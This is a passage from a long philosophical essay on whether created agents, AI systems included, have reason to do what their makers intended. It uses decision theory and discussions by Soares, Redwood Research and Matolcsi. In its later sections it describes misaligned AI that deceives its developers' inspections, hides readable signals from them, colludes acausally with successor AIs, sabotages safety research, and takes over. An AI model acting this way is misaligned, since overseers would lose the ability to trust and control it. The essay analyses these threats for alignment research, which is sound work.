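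An agent can also value its life in a way that doesn't support the argument. People who care about keeping promises want to keep the ones they make, but they don't make extra promises just to keep them. An agent might similarly want its life to go well if it has one, without wanting to have one. It would then value never existing the same as a life in which it gets both boxes, and value a life with only one box $100 less. In the formula for Prometheus, this sets V at −$200. If Prometheus is right 99% of the time, the policy of taking only B is worth −$99 and the policy of taking both is worth $0, so the agent takes both.

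### The agent its maker would have made instead

A maker who rejects one agent will often create another. Derek Parfit raised a difficulty about such choices, called the non-identity problem. In one of his cases, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now instead of waiting several years. The child has a poor start but a life worth living. If the girl had waited, she would have conceived a different child from a different egg. Her decision seems wrong, yet it is hard to say who is worse off because of it. The problem is widespread, because even a split-second delay in conception would probably produce a different person.

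A created agent is in a similar position to this child. Suppose its maker attached a harsh condition to its existence and would otherwise have created someone else. The agent can't complain that its maker made it worse off. But this gives it no reason to fulfil the condition, and it may still have a different complaint. Some philosophers hold that a choice can wrong a person, or be bad for them, without making them worse off.

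The possibility of a replacement also affects V. HonoreDB valued his own existence for the good it did the universe. If Prometheus would have used the next blueprint to create someone who did just as much good, V would be zero, because the universe would have lost nothing. If the replacement would have been better by $100 or more, one-boxing would never be the better policy, however accurate Prometheus's predictions were. An agent that wants to exist for its own sake can ignore the replacement. When makers have plenty of blueprints, a selfish agent may have a stronger reason than an impartial one to act as its maker predicted.

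### Instance, stored model and procedure

A program can run in many copies, so it isn't obvious whose interest counts as self-interest. It could be the interest of the instance (a single run of the program), the stored model (the file used to start further runs), or the decision procedure (the part of the computation that determines the choice, which other programs may share).

Suppose a programmer reads a program's code before running it. She runs it fifty times if she expects each run to give her $10 of the $100 it earns, and once otherwise. An instance ends up with $90 if it pays and $100 if it doesn't, so a selfish instance that takes its existence as known refuses to pay. Across all runs, paying yields 50 × $90 = $4,500 and refusing yields $100. If the stored program's only interest is in being kept, and the programmer keeps the file either way, what the instances do doesn't affect that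 interest.

The instances, the file and the procedure also have different origins. Most of the instances exist because of the programmer's prediction, but she already had the file when she made that prediction. The procedure, considered as a piece of mathematics, was never created and can't be destroyed. It can only run more or less often, and it is doubtful that running more often benefits anyone unless the individual runs are good for someone.

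Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *Can you control the past?*, thinks an agent should nevertheless identify with the procedure, because its policy determines which instances exist as well as what they do. He imagines identical copies in rooms numbered 1 to 5, each writing a whole number on a blackboard. A room is occupied only if its number is within one of the number they write. If they write 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If they write 7, all the rooms are empty. An agent that identified with the copy in one particular room would be identifying with something whose existence depends on what it writes.

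Nesov admits that it can be unclear which procedure an agent is. For example, an agent that thinks for too long can lose control over some of its instances. If an agent reasons for much longer than its maker expected, it may no longer be running the procedure she examined.

What CDT recommends can depend on whose interests the agent cares about. A CDT agent that might be the predictor's simulation takes one box in Newcomb's problem if all it wants is for the real chooser to get the money. Carlsmith supposes instead that the simulation and the real chooser each care only about themselves, and that the predictor will shut the simulation down once it has chosen. The simulation then gets nothing whatever it does, while the real chooser loses $1,000 by taking one box. An agent that thinks it equally likely to be either therefore expects to do $500 better by taking both boxes.

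An FDT agent that cares only about itself still takes one box here, because it supposes that its real and simulated choices vary together. With a perfect predictor, it expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 from one-boxing and 0.5 × $1,000 from two-boxing. So an agent can reason about the output of a procedure that runs in several places while caring what happens in only one of them. Carlsmith's software twins do the same if they cooperate, since neither cares what happens to the other.

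Some agents have no self-interest in any of these senses. A program that only wants mathematicians to have more proofs values its existence for the proofs it will produce. It can easily compare a world that contains it with one that doesn't by counting the proofs in each. But if its maker would otherwise have started an equally good program, it has little reason to care which one she started.

### Gratitude

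Someone who rejects these self-interested arguments may still feel that the agent owes its maker something. The most natural moral explanation is gratitude, which doesn't require the agent to have influenced the past or to set aside the knowledge that it exists. Gratitude may not even require existing to be better than never existing. Parfit thought that causing someone to exist could benefit them, and be good for them, without being better for them than never existing.

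But people owe gratitude mainly for benefits that someone gave them out of goodwill. In Gregory Kavka's slave child case, a couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave, for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have had a different child or none. The child plainly owes the couple no gratitude for creating him, because they did it for the money and knew what would happen to him. So bringing someone into existence isn't enough to earn their gratitude.

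The programmer who starts only agents that will pay her is far less wicked than the couple, but she is also acting for money. If the agent owes her thanks, it is the kind a customer owes a shopkeeper. A maker who started an agent out of kindness, without trying to predict whether it would pay, would have a better claim to its gratitude. So gratitude is a poor explanation of why an agent should do what its origin required, since the agent would owe the most gratitude when its origin required nothing.

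It also matters whether the maker could have had this particular agent in mind. Prometheus could look at a blueprint of a person and wish that person well. Before conception, parents can want a child, but they can't yet want the particular child they end up with. Parfit adds that few people could claim they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Yet nobody thinks they owe the inventors thanks for their birth, because the inventors weren't trying to benefit them.

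### A promise the agent never made

Unlike Parfit's hitchhiker, who promised to pay the driver, a created agent promised its maker nothing. One might argue that the agent would have promised to pay if its maker could have asked before creating it, since a life with $1,000 less is better than no life, and that it should keep the promise it would have made.

A promise normally binds people because they gave someone their word and invited that person to rely on it. The programmer relied only on her own prediction, and the agent had no part in that. Once the agent is running, the two can make a real agreement about the future. But if the agent then promises to repay her for having started it, its reason to pay comes from this new promise, which it was free not to make.

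One of Carlsmith's readers says that a hitchhiker who has successfully committed himself no longer makes a decision in the city, because paying is the only thing he can do. Carlsmith replies that people often don't think of commitments as removing the choice, since keeping a promise is still a choice. If the programmer built the agent so that it couldn't refuse, there would be no question about what it has reason to do. But if the agent can refuse, we need an explanation of how a promise it never made could bind it.

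This is harder to explain when the maker has wicked aims. The slave's life is worth living, so his guardian angel would have accepted the contract on his behalf if he would otherwise never have existed. The argument from an unmade promise therefore implies that he would be bound to serve. But if someone actually promised to be a slave because he would otherwise have been left to die, few people would think he had to keep his word. A promise that nobody made can't bind the slave more tightly than a real one would. A real promise to commit murder wouldn't oblige anyone to do it either.

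The updateless argument from self-interest doesn't have this limit. Suppose a maker creates only agents that she expects to poison her rival. She is right 99% of the time, and she won't harm the rival without such an agent. Let H be how much the agent minds the poisoning, measured on the same scale as V. The two policies are worth:

- poison the rival: 0.99 × (V − H)
- refuse: 0.01 × V

If V is positive, poisoning is the better policy whenever H is less than about 99% of V. An agent that doesn't care about the rival at all would do it for any positive V. Only the agent's own values can stop it, which is a good reason not to call this argument moral.

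### Drescher's reciprocity

In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher tries to bring self-interest and morality together. According to a 2009 review, also titled *Good and Real*, the book tries to derive "ought" from "is". The book first explains why we should take one box in Newcomb's problem, then extends the same reasoning. Drescher shares Carlsmith's view that people can make choices in a deterministic universe, and argues for it in his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009).

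Drescher's central example is a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. If defecting is the right choice for one player, it is also right for another player in the same position. Cooperating can't cause the other player to cooperate, but it can entail that they do, so Drescher counts it as a means to their cooperation. He contrasts asking "What's in it for me?", which concerns the effects of an act, with asking "How would I like it if others treated me that way?", which concerns what others would do if acting that way were right. He connects the second question with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow.

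According to *acausal trade*, a page on the forum LessWrong, Drescher was developing an idea that Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. In one of Hofstadter's games, twenty players who can't communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, which is paid only if exactly one player asks. If they all reason alike and reach a definite answer, either everyone asks or nobody does, and they all get nothing. They do best if each asks with a probability of one in twenty. The chance that exactly one asks is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, so each player wins almost $19 million on average.

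Drescher's approach relies on the agents being identical or at least similar. That suits the father and child who reason alike about having children, and Bob the Jerk, who would be making the same decision if the positions were reversed. It suits the programmer and her agent less well, since she decides whether to start a program and it decides whether to pay. She only has to foresee what it will do, not reason as it does. The agent could apply Drescher's question by asking how it would like an agent to treat it if it were the maker. It would like to be paid, but this gives it a self-interested reason to pay only if its answer bears on whether she started it, which their similarity doesn't establish.

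Whether such reasons are moral depends on whom they cover. An agent that cooperates only as a means to others' cooperation has no reason to help someone whose choices aren't connected with its own, such as a baby, an animal or a stranger who reasons differently. Most people think moral reasons extend to all of them.

If a wicked maker wants the agent to help poison people, the agent's conclusion depends on how it describes its choice. If it asks how makers would like their creations to treat them, it will conclude that it should help. If it asks how it would like to live among agents that poison people whenever their makers want it, it will refuse, since it might be a victim itself. The second description seems better because it includes everyone affected by the act. But the agent has a reason of Drescher's kind to put itself in the victim's place only if its refusal is connected with how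 other agents would treat it.

### Caring about others

An agent can also cooperate because of what it wants. Schwarz describes a woman called Twinky and her clone, whom the police are holding separately. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If both stay silent, each gets one year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. If Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she adds the two sentences together:

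| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is now never worse for her, and it is better if her clone stays silent too. She doesn't need to suppose that her choice influences the clone's.

Twinky could still stay silent if she cared less about her clone than this. Suppose she minds each year of her clone's sentence half as much as a year of her own. If the clone stays silent, she minds the result of staying silent as much as 1.5 years of her own in prison, and the result of confessing as much as 5. If the clone confesses, the figures are 10 for silence and 7.5 for confessing. She therefore stays silent if she thinks her clone is more than about 42% likely to do so.

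Schwarz uses this to answer the suggestion that evolution should have favoured agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins, even if such choices are irrational. Evolution could have produced much the same behaviour in people who follow CDT, by making them care about each other or too proud to give in to a blackmailer. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* traces people's sense of fairness, honour and sympathy to ancestors who faced the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and argues that nobody with a normal brain can really pretend to be selfish. This is a reason to be careful with intuitions about creation cases, since someone who feels that the agent should pay the programmer may be responding to a sense of fairness that they can't switch off, even though the story says that the agent cares only about money.

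Schwarz's caring agent will sometimes do what its origin required, but only when somebody benefits. If the programmer needs the $1,000 more than the agent does, an agent that cares about her as much as itself will pay. A programmer who can foresee this will start the agent, which therefore gets the advantage of being an agent that pays, without having to reason about the past. Prometheus's case is different, because leaving the $100 in box A benefits nobody. A caring CDT agent takes both boxes, as Schwarz says it would in transparent Newcomb, so Prometheus files the agent's blueprint away. Schwarz doesn't consider this much of a drawback, because situations like Newcomb's problem practically never arise.

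An agent that cares about people in general also behaves well even if its maker is wicked. It refuses to poison the maker's rival because it weighs the harm to the rival as well as the benefit to the maker, whereas an agent that cared only about its maker would go ahead. Designers who want to build Schwarz's kind of agent therefore have to decide whom it cares about.

### Helping a maker because she is the maker

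An agent may have several of these reasons at once, and helping its maker doesn't show which of them it acts on. One way to separate them is to change one fact about the case at a time and ask which reasons would remain.

| Reason | The person who benefits did not create the agent | The maker predicted nothing and set no condition | The act benefits nobody, but the maker wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
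| Updateless self-interest | no | no | yes |
| Gratitude | no | yes | perhaps |
| A promise the agent would have made | no | no | yes |
| Care for others | yes | yes | no |

Drescher's reciprocity leads to the same choices as updateless self-interest, except that it can extend to a stranger whose choices are connected with the agent's. If the agent would give the $1,000 to anyone who needed it as much as the programmer does, its reason has nothing to do with her having created it. If it would pay her but not an equally needy stranger, and would still pay if she had started it on a whim, its reason depends on her having created it but not on her prediction. It has the kind of reason described in the updateless argument only if it would stop paying once it learned that she had predicted nothing.

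Adoption separates some of these reasons in human families. A sperm donor may have done nothing for a child except make its existence possible, while the adoptive parents raised it for eighteen years but played no part in its conception. Most people would say the grown child has much more reason to look after the adoptive parents than the donor. If so, what children owe their parents comes mainly from how the parents treated them after they were born. The same could be true of the programmer. If she keeps the agent running, repairs it when it fails and deals with it honestly, it has a reason to help her. It would have the same reason to help a colleague who took over the work on the second day.

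## Would an AI have reason to keep faith with its makers?

In the comments on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, HonoreDB remarks that his argument about Prometheus suggests "a truly marvelous hack" for creating an AI that wants to fulfil its creators' intentions. He doesn't explain the hack, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose developers can examine a finished system, and they release it only if they expect it to use its powers partly for their benefit. A system that chooses between policies would see that they will release it if its policy is to cooperate, leaving it free to use the rest of its powers for its own aims, but won't release it if its policy is to betray them. So it cooperates, and continues to do so even after it becomes too powerful for anyone to force it to.

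This argument is attractive because it would work for almost any goal the system had. Developers don't know how to reliably give an AI good values, but here they would need only a system that has some use for being released and that chooses as an FDT or updateless agent does. (A CDT or EDT system would take its release as known and keep everything.) On the hopeful view, even an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, the standard example of a pointless aim, would hand over half of everything it could reach, because that was the condition for getting the other half.

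Nate Soares, who introduced FDT with Yudkowsky, rejects this view in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He thinks people have mistaken FDT agents for friendly ones. In his parable, someone puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another without predicting what the agent will choose, and an FDT agent takes both. It would also defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. An FDT agent gives something up only when getting what it wants depends on giving that thing up. Developers who would release a system regardless of how it would act are like the rock, because their choice doesn't depend on the system's.

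### A guess is not a test

Let a be the chance that the developers release a system that would keep the bargain, and let k be the share of resources that this system retains. Let b be the chance that they release a system that would break the bargain and take everything. If the system values resources in proportion to their amount and counts never being released as zero, keeping faith is worth a × k and breaking faith is worth b. Keeping faith is the better policy only if ak is greater than b. Suppose the developers ask for half:

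| How the developers decide | a | b | Keep faith | Break faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weak test | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| A better test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| A hopeful guess | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the weak test, the developers have asked for too much. The system will keep faith only if k is greater than b/a, which is about 0.56, so they could have asked for at most 44%. With the better test, they could ask for nearly 78%. If they can only guess, they can't get anything, because any share less than the whole is worth less to the system than betraying them.

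The last row is Soares's own example. From a limited reading of the code, the developers estimate a 50% chance that the system will hand over half the universe. They release it because the expected quarter of the universe seems better than what the next AI would give them. Their estimate might be accurate across all the systems that look like this one, but they would have released a system that looked the same and would give them nothing, for the same reason.

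Soares insists that a and b must describe one particular system. Developers are probably better than chance at telling trustworthy systems from treacherous ones, but that gives a system no reason to keep faith with them if they would have approved it whether or not it was trustworthy. Once released, the system can study what its developers did and see whether they looked for treachery in the right place.

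This makes the bargain harder to enforce than the table suggests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the test correctly follows the system's reasoning, and that otherwise it passes everything. Then a is 1 and b is 0.2, so always keeping faith (worth 0.5) beats always breaking it (worth 0.2). But the system could plan to keep faith only if it later finds that the test had followed its reasoning. That policy is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, better than either, and an updateless agent can adopt it like any other policy. The developers still receive their half in 80% of cases, but they would receive it in only 1% if their test had a 1% chance of following the system's reasoning.

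### What the makers would have to see

Soares doubts that people could test well enough whether an AI would keep the bargain. A system that would keep it has an incentive to make its reasoning legible to the developers, but a system that would break it has an even stronger incentive to seem legible, because it stands to gain twice as much. As long as nobody can interpret in detail the numbers that make up an AI, a treacherous system can offer any argument that a faithful one can. Letting a system argue at length gives it more chances to deceive.

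A system with some control over its own mind could go further and hide something like a password in a small part of itself that it keeps too obscure for humans to read. A more advanced civilization could find the password and would know that the system cooperates with anyone able to find it. The developers would mostly understand the system's mind, and it would seem trustworthy to them. The system could then betray them without losing its more capable trading partners.

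One might reply that some of those partners would refuse to deal with a system that hides things. Soares doubts that all of them together could offer as much as the system gains by betraying its makers, which is half of the reachable universe. A commenter on his essay finds this unproven. Others can give little to a system that wants everything made into one particular thing unless they give up a lot themselves. But if the system mainly wants one particular thing never to be made, a great many others could agree not to make it while giving up almost nothing.

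The developers would also have to specify what the system owes them. Soares imagines them asking for half the universe in diamonds. The system doesn't think in English, and even "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" leaves a lot unspecified. What people want is far harder to define than a diamond. If the developers teach the system with examples labelled good and bad, it may learn to produce whatever people would label good, including things that only look good.

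A commenter objects that a superintelligent system would know what people meant, probably better than they do. The reply in the discussion is that the training examples might still have led it to aim at something else, however well it understood their purpose. That seems right about training, but the objection is stronger for a bargain, because a system that will be released only if it keeps its side has a reason to work out what its side is. Another commenter suggests telling the system to do the translating. The developers would then have to check that the idea in the system's commitment was the one they meant, and that no hidden part of the system would overwrite the commitment later. Specifying what the system owes therefore becomes part of the problem of inspecting it.

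Soares concludes that anyone who could carry out this inspection wouldn't need the bargain. If they could verify that a system would be generous because of a deal, they could also verify the simpler property of being generous without one. They could keep a paperclip-maker suspended until it wrote code for a different AI that they could see would leave 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and use the rest for human purposes. If it refused, they could store it and try another.

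One of Soares's readers thinks the stored systems could demand a larger share. Suppose the developers' methods might produce any of ten equally likely systems. If each would accept 0.1%, each can expect 0.01% before anyone knows which will be created. If all ten would refuse anything less than half, and the developers eventually give in, each can expect 5%. Refusing is therefore the better policy for the systems unless the developers are prepared to hold out. This affects how much the developers would have to offer, but not Soares's main point, because they still couldn't get anything in return without being able to read the system they were dealing with.

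### The next system in line

A good test is no use if the developers ignore its result. Soares expects that a bureaucratic process would release the system anyway, on the grounds that a competitor was close behind. This would raise b towards a.

Competitors also cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the first developer's system wants paperclips and won't be released unless it promises half of everything to humans. A rival's system, due a few months later, wants staples. A commenter describes how the two could agree through acausal trade, an exchange between parties who can't affect each other but can predict each other's behavior. The first system refuses the humans' terms and stays locked up, which lets the second come into existence. The second then makes three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples, leaving nothing for the humans. Both systems do better than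 they would have if the first had accepted the humans' offer.

The same commenter thinks the humans would keep some leverage, because the second system starts later and so can't reach as much of the universe. Only the first developer can offer the first system that head start. The commenter guesses that a six-month head start might be worth one galaxy, or perhaps ten. Competition would then reduce what the developers could demand to the value of the head start.

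The staple agreement also assumes that the first system can predict what a system that doesn't exist yet will do once it has the whole universe at its disposal. Soares thinks human developers can't make that kind of prediction. A superintelligence might be able to, but a system that people could still keep locked up might not be superintelligent.

### Asking for much less

The best objection to Soares concerns how much a misaligned AI would give humans. One critic in the discussion accepts that decision theory won't get people a large fraction of the universe, but thinks such an AI is fairly likely to devote between a trillionth and a millionth of its resources to what living humans want. The critic complains that most of Soares's essay is spent refuting the claim that people would get half the universe.

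If the developers ask for a millionth of the universe, k in the formula is 0.999999, and keeping faith is the better choice as long as b is lower than a by more than one part in a million. Almost any test whose result depends at all on what the system would do could make b that much lower. That share of the universe would still be enormous by human standards.

Soares does consider small shares near the end, putting one star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. To justify keeping it, the AI would have to assign a probability below 10⁻²⁴ to the developers' decision having depended on its conduct, which is about the chance of correctly calling 80 coin tosses in a row. He thinks a superintelligence with a star to gain could become that confident, provided that the decision really hadn't depended on its conduct. Nobody can test this claim, and a system with any lasting doubt about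 how its makers chose would find a star system a small thing to give up.

Another of his readers doubts that more study would settle the matter. One AI might see its choices as linked to those of anything that reasons even remotely like it, while another might see a link only with near-exact copies of itself. The reader suspects that both designs are natural and that neither AI would see a reason to change. If so, whether a released system sees a connection between its conduct and its makers' decision may depend on how they built it. The reader adds, however, that the looser link would affect the AI's behaviour in ways people couldn't steer towards anything they wanted.

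The critic who hopes an AI would leave people a small share of its resources doesn't think this would make them safe. An AI that meant to leave them a millionth might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict with them or while racing against other AIs.

How a system values resources may matter more than how well anyone can read it. The calculations above assumed that half the universe is worth half as much as all of it. Suppose instead that value grows with the square root of the amount, so that half is worth about 71% of the whole. With the weak test, keeping faith is then worth 0.9 × 0.71, or about 0.64, against 0.5 for breaking it, so the bargain that failed in the first row of the table now succeeds. Forethought's *Project Ideas* lists diminishing returns to resources among traits that would make an AI better for others to deal with. Developers would still have to know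 how to give an AI this trait, but that is less ambitious than teaching it everything people value.

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, replies to Soares. He expects AI to improve slowly enough for people to keep up, and he thinks methods for eliciting a model's knowledge would create the dependence that Soares says is missing. Such methods would lower b, so this objection targets the right part of Soares's argument. Soares could answer that people with such good methods should use them to build a trustworthy AI. Noosphere89 also argues that an infinite universe contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many unfriendly AIs, so the two sides would bargain as equals and split everything in half. One reader asks how anyone could divide that infinity. Two infinite populations needn't have equal weight, and a rule that assigned them weights could easily favour one side.

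A commenter on Soares's essay suggests, more radically, that a complete updateless theory might require an agent to set aside even its knowledge of which agent it is. An AI following such a theory would choose as if it might turn out to be one of its makers, so it would have a reason to treat them well. The commenter admits that the idea could be crazy. The argument also has little to do with creation, because the AI would have the same reason to be kind to anyone else it might have been.

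### Paying for cooperation afterwards

More recent proposals offer the system something in return for what it does next, without appealing to its origin. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers systems that secretly pursue their own aims but have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its main story, set in 2028, an AI company relies on a model called CoCo-Q, which wants to seize power but knows it can't, so it quietly sabotages safety research instead. Nine months later the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which goes on to take over.

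If CoCo-R's aims differ from CoCo-Q's, both CoCo-Q and the humans have lost. They might have avoided this with an agreement. CoCo-Q would reveal that it was misaligned, stop its sabotage and report the security flaws it knew about. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the model's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the agreement.

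CoCo-Q could find this attractive without thinking about why it exists. Suppose it has a 1% chance of taking everything, and the humans offer it 5% of everything. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that they will pay, the offer is worth 2% in expectation, compared with 1% for attempting a takeover, so a CDT agent that values resources in proportion to their amount accepts. The humans can pay after checking what it did, so they don't have to read its mind first. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* recommends paying once AI has transformed the world, when it should be extremely cheap both to check an AI's record and to reward it lavishly. An AI that expects such a payment has an ordinary reason to want people still in charge when the payment is due.

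An early system could look for a better offer from its successors, as the paperclip-maker did from the staple-maker. Redwood Research thinks humans have a massive advantage over those successors because humans already exist and can negotiate. A successor might have different aims, might never win, or might see no reason to reward a predecessor it had no agreement with. The organisation compares the early system to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying the city in the hope that the conquerors will be grateful.

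*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes three things people might get from an AI in a trade: useful work, a promise not to take over, and evidence of misalignment, which people can often verify at once. It rates the promise lowest, because the AI could give up one means of seizing power while holding back another, and people might not find out until it was too late. But the argument from creation was supposed to secure this promise.

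It is also unclear who would be making the promise. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) asks whether an agreement with one chat would bind other chats with the same model. According to the taxonomy, it needn't if the humans only want evidence, because a single run of the model can show how it has been cheating and the developers can pay it immediately. For work lasting many months, the other runs would also have to honour the agreement, which the developers might arrange by training the model on documents about it.

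### When the makers owe the debt

These agreements reverse the order of the release bargain, in which the makers first release the system and it does its part later, when they can no longer compel it. Here the system first exposes itself, and the makers do their part later, when they no longer need anything from it. The makers are then in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker at the cash machine.

Redwood Research regards the credibility of human promises as the main obstacle, and some of its suggestions resemble the hitchhiker's reasoning. If AIs are good at telling real offers from fake ones, only people who would keep their promises can make a deal, so people have an incentive to be sincere. It also suggests that a civilization that broke its promises might put off others that would trade only with promise-keepers. A commenter is puzzled by this, because breaking a promise is evidence that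 similar civilizations break theirs too, and it is hard to see how it would separate the promise-breaker from them. The point about AIs is more useful because it concerns a predictor that people would really be dealing with.

An AI has good reasons to doubt its developers' offers. Developers can give a model false beliefs through training, and they often use invented situations to test whether it will misbehave, so a generous offer could be another test. The law doesn't let an AI own property or sue. A reader of *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* adds that no company can guarantee how people will treat its models in the distant future, and worries that such promises could make human promises less credible. The taxonomy therefore favours quick payments that nobody can take back. Transformer reports a proposal for AI companies to mark genuine offers with a tag they would never use on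 a false one, and to compensate models they have deceived in safety tests.

According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would stop lying to experimenters if it could openly object to tasks it disliked. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But the money made no more difference than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. So the model responded to being offered an alternative to lying, and there is little sign that it did so for the donation.

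Payment can also encourage scheming. An AI that heard of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence of its own scheming could scheme in order to sell the evidence. The law professor Peter Salib points out to the publication Transformer that a model that confesses may get a bad deal even if the developers pay, since they may then modify it or withhold it from use.

A system might keep an agreement both because it will be paid and because its makers chose it for its good faith. If the foundation lost all its money, the system would no longer have the first reason, but it would still have the one based on its creation. It would lose that reason too, as the programmer's agent would, if it learned that its makers had predicted nothing.

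The difference matters most if the system becomes powerful enough to take whatever anyone could offer it. Promised payment would not restrain it then, so apart from its own values, only a reason based on its creation could. But that reason exists only if its makers could tell, while they were still able to confine it, how it would reason after gaining that power.

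## Can threats, rewards or simulations influence an agent's creation?

An AI that depends on people to build it might try to influence them through what it would do to them later. In 2010 a contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing as Roko, suggested that a future AI might punish people who had known they could help create it but had not done so. In the post, which LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes, Roko had in mind people who knew about threats to humanity's survival and gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment was supposed to make people give more before the AI existed. The idea is now known as Roko's basilisk, after a science fiction story about an image that erases the mind of anyone who sees it.

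Roko meant his post as an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that an ideal AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Roko argued that, given Yudkowsky's own decision theory, even this AI might punish people. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject, which led many outsiders to conclude that he believed the threat. He later said that he had thought Roko was obviously wrong, but feared that some variant of the idea might work.

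### What the threat needs

Roko's AI is in much the same position as the programmer's agent. It already exists, and punishing people would use up resources without changing what they did. A CDT agent therefore has no reason to punish them. Neither does an EDT agent that knows who helped, because punishing them is no longer evidence about their help. (Either might punish people to frighten others who could still oppose it, but that would be ordinary deterrence.)

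An agent that chooses between policies might have a reason. Let G be what a person's help is worth to the AI, and let C be the cost of punishing someone who didn't help. Let h₁ be the chance that the person helps if the AI's policy is to punish, and h₀ the chance if it isn't. The policy of punishing is better when

(h₁ − h₀) × G > (1 − h₁) × C.

Punishment might use very little of a powerful AI's resources. If G is 1,000, C is 1 and h₀ is 10%, raising the chance of help by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to make the policy worthwhile. But if h₁ and h₀ are equal, the policy only wastes resources.

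The two chances can differ only if people respond to the AI's actual policy. Someone who gives money after reading Roko's post is responding to the post, and would have been just as frightened if the AI were never going to punish anyone. To respond to the policy itself, the person has to predict it accurately. In an example on LessWrong, Alice can read the source code of a would-be blackmailer called Bob. If Bob follows CDT, she sees that he won't carry out the threat and ignores him. If he follows a theory like FDT, he can reason that she has in effect a copy of his code in her head, so what she does depends on what he would do.

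Nobody can read the code of an AI that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky also points out that a blackmailer would most like people to believe its threat without having to carry it out, so a person would have to know the AI well enough to rule out a bluff. He thinks nobody on Earth knows enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to be.

Even someone who could predict the AI perfectly could refuse to give in. If a person's policy is to ignore threats, h₁ equals h₀, and an AI that foresees or works out this policy has no reason to punish them. The policy harms the person only if the AI punishes people anyway, out of malice or by mistake. Yudkowsky recommends accepting every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignoring all blackmail. He calls this an obvious equilibrium but admits he had no formal proof. According to LessWrong, nobody has shown formally whether an agent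 following a theory like his would ever give in to blackmail. If it would, that would be a reason to doubt the theory.

### Promising a reward instead

The AI could instead plan to reward the people who helped. This runs into the same difficulty about time, because a CDT agent that already exists has no more reason to reward past help than to punish its absence. If a reward costs the AI R, the policy of rewarding people is better than doing nothing when

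(h₁ − h₀) × G > h₁ × R.

The AI has to give a reward whenever the person helps, but it carries out a threat only when the person doesn't. It would therefore never have to carry out a threat that always worked. This makes threats attractive to the AI, but the person would prefer offers. People known to respond to offers get more of them, and the same is true of threats, so an agent that can choose its policy has a reason to treat the two differently.

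Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart. Suppose an AI gives everyone a comfortable life except those who refused to help build it. The AI could call the comfortable life a reward, while the people left out could call their exclusion a punishment. One test is to ask how the AI would have treated people if it had no hope of influencing anyone. It is making a threat if it would have given everyone a comfortable life, and an offer if it would have given nobody anything. Applying this test requires even more knowledge of the AI than predicting what it will do.

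An AI could also bluff about rewards. It would prefer people to help in expectation of a reward it never gives, so an offer from an unknown future AI deserves little more belief than a threat from one. People trying to influence an AI are in a better position to be believed, because the AI may be able to find out a lot about them.

### Rewarding an AI that cannot tell where it is

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes that people use this advantage on an AI that has seized power. An AI that thinks it may be living in a simulation has a reason to do what the people running the simulation want, even if no such people exist. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later discussed it in *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

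Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three things is true: species like ours almost always die out before they can run detailed simulations of their past, almost none of those that survive choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the third possibility a "substantial probability". He reasons that if simulated people with experiences like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, and nobody can tell which kind they are, almost everyone who guesses that they are not simulated will be wrong. He thinks such considerations may affect what a superintelligent AI chooses to do.

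Matolcsi supposes that some civilisations like ours will build an AI that shares their aims and then control a large part of the universe. He wants them to use a little of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that is only just capable of taking over its world. Once the AI has taken over, the simulators watch how it behaves.

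The simulators approve if the AI prevents anyone from building a dangerous rival, leaves people unharmed, and rewrites itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

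Consider an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it is in a simulation of this kind, complying gains it ten planets. If it is in the real world, complying costs it the Earth. Let s be its probability that it is in the simulation. Complying is better when

s × 10 > (1 − s) × 1,

which means that s only has to be above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

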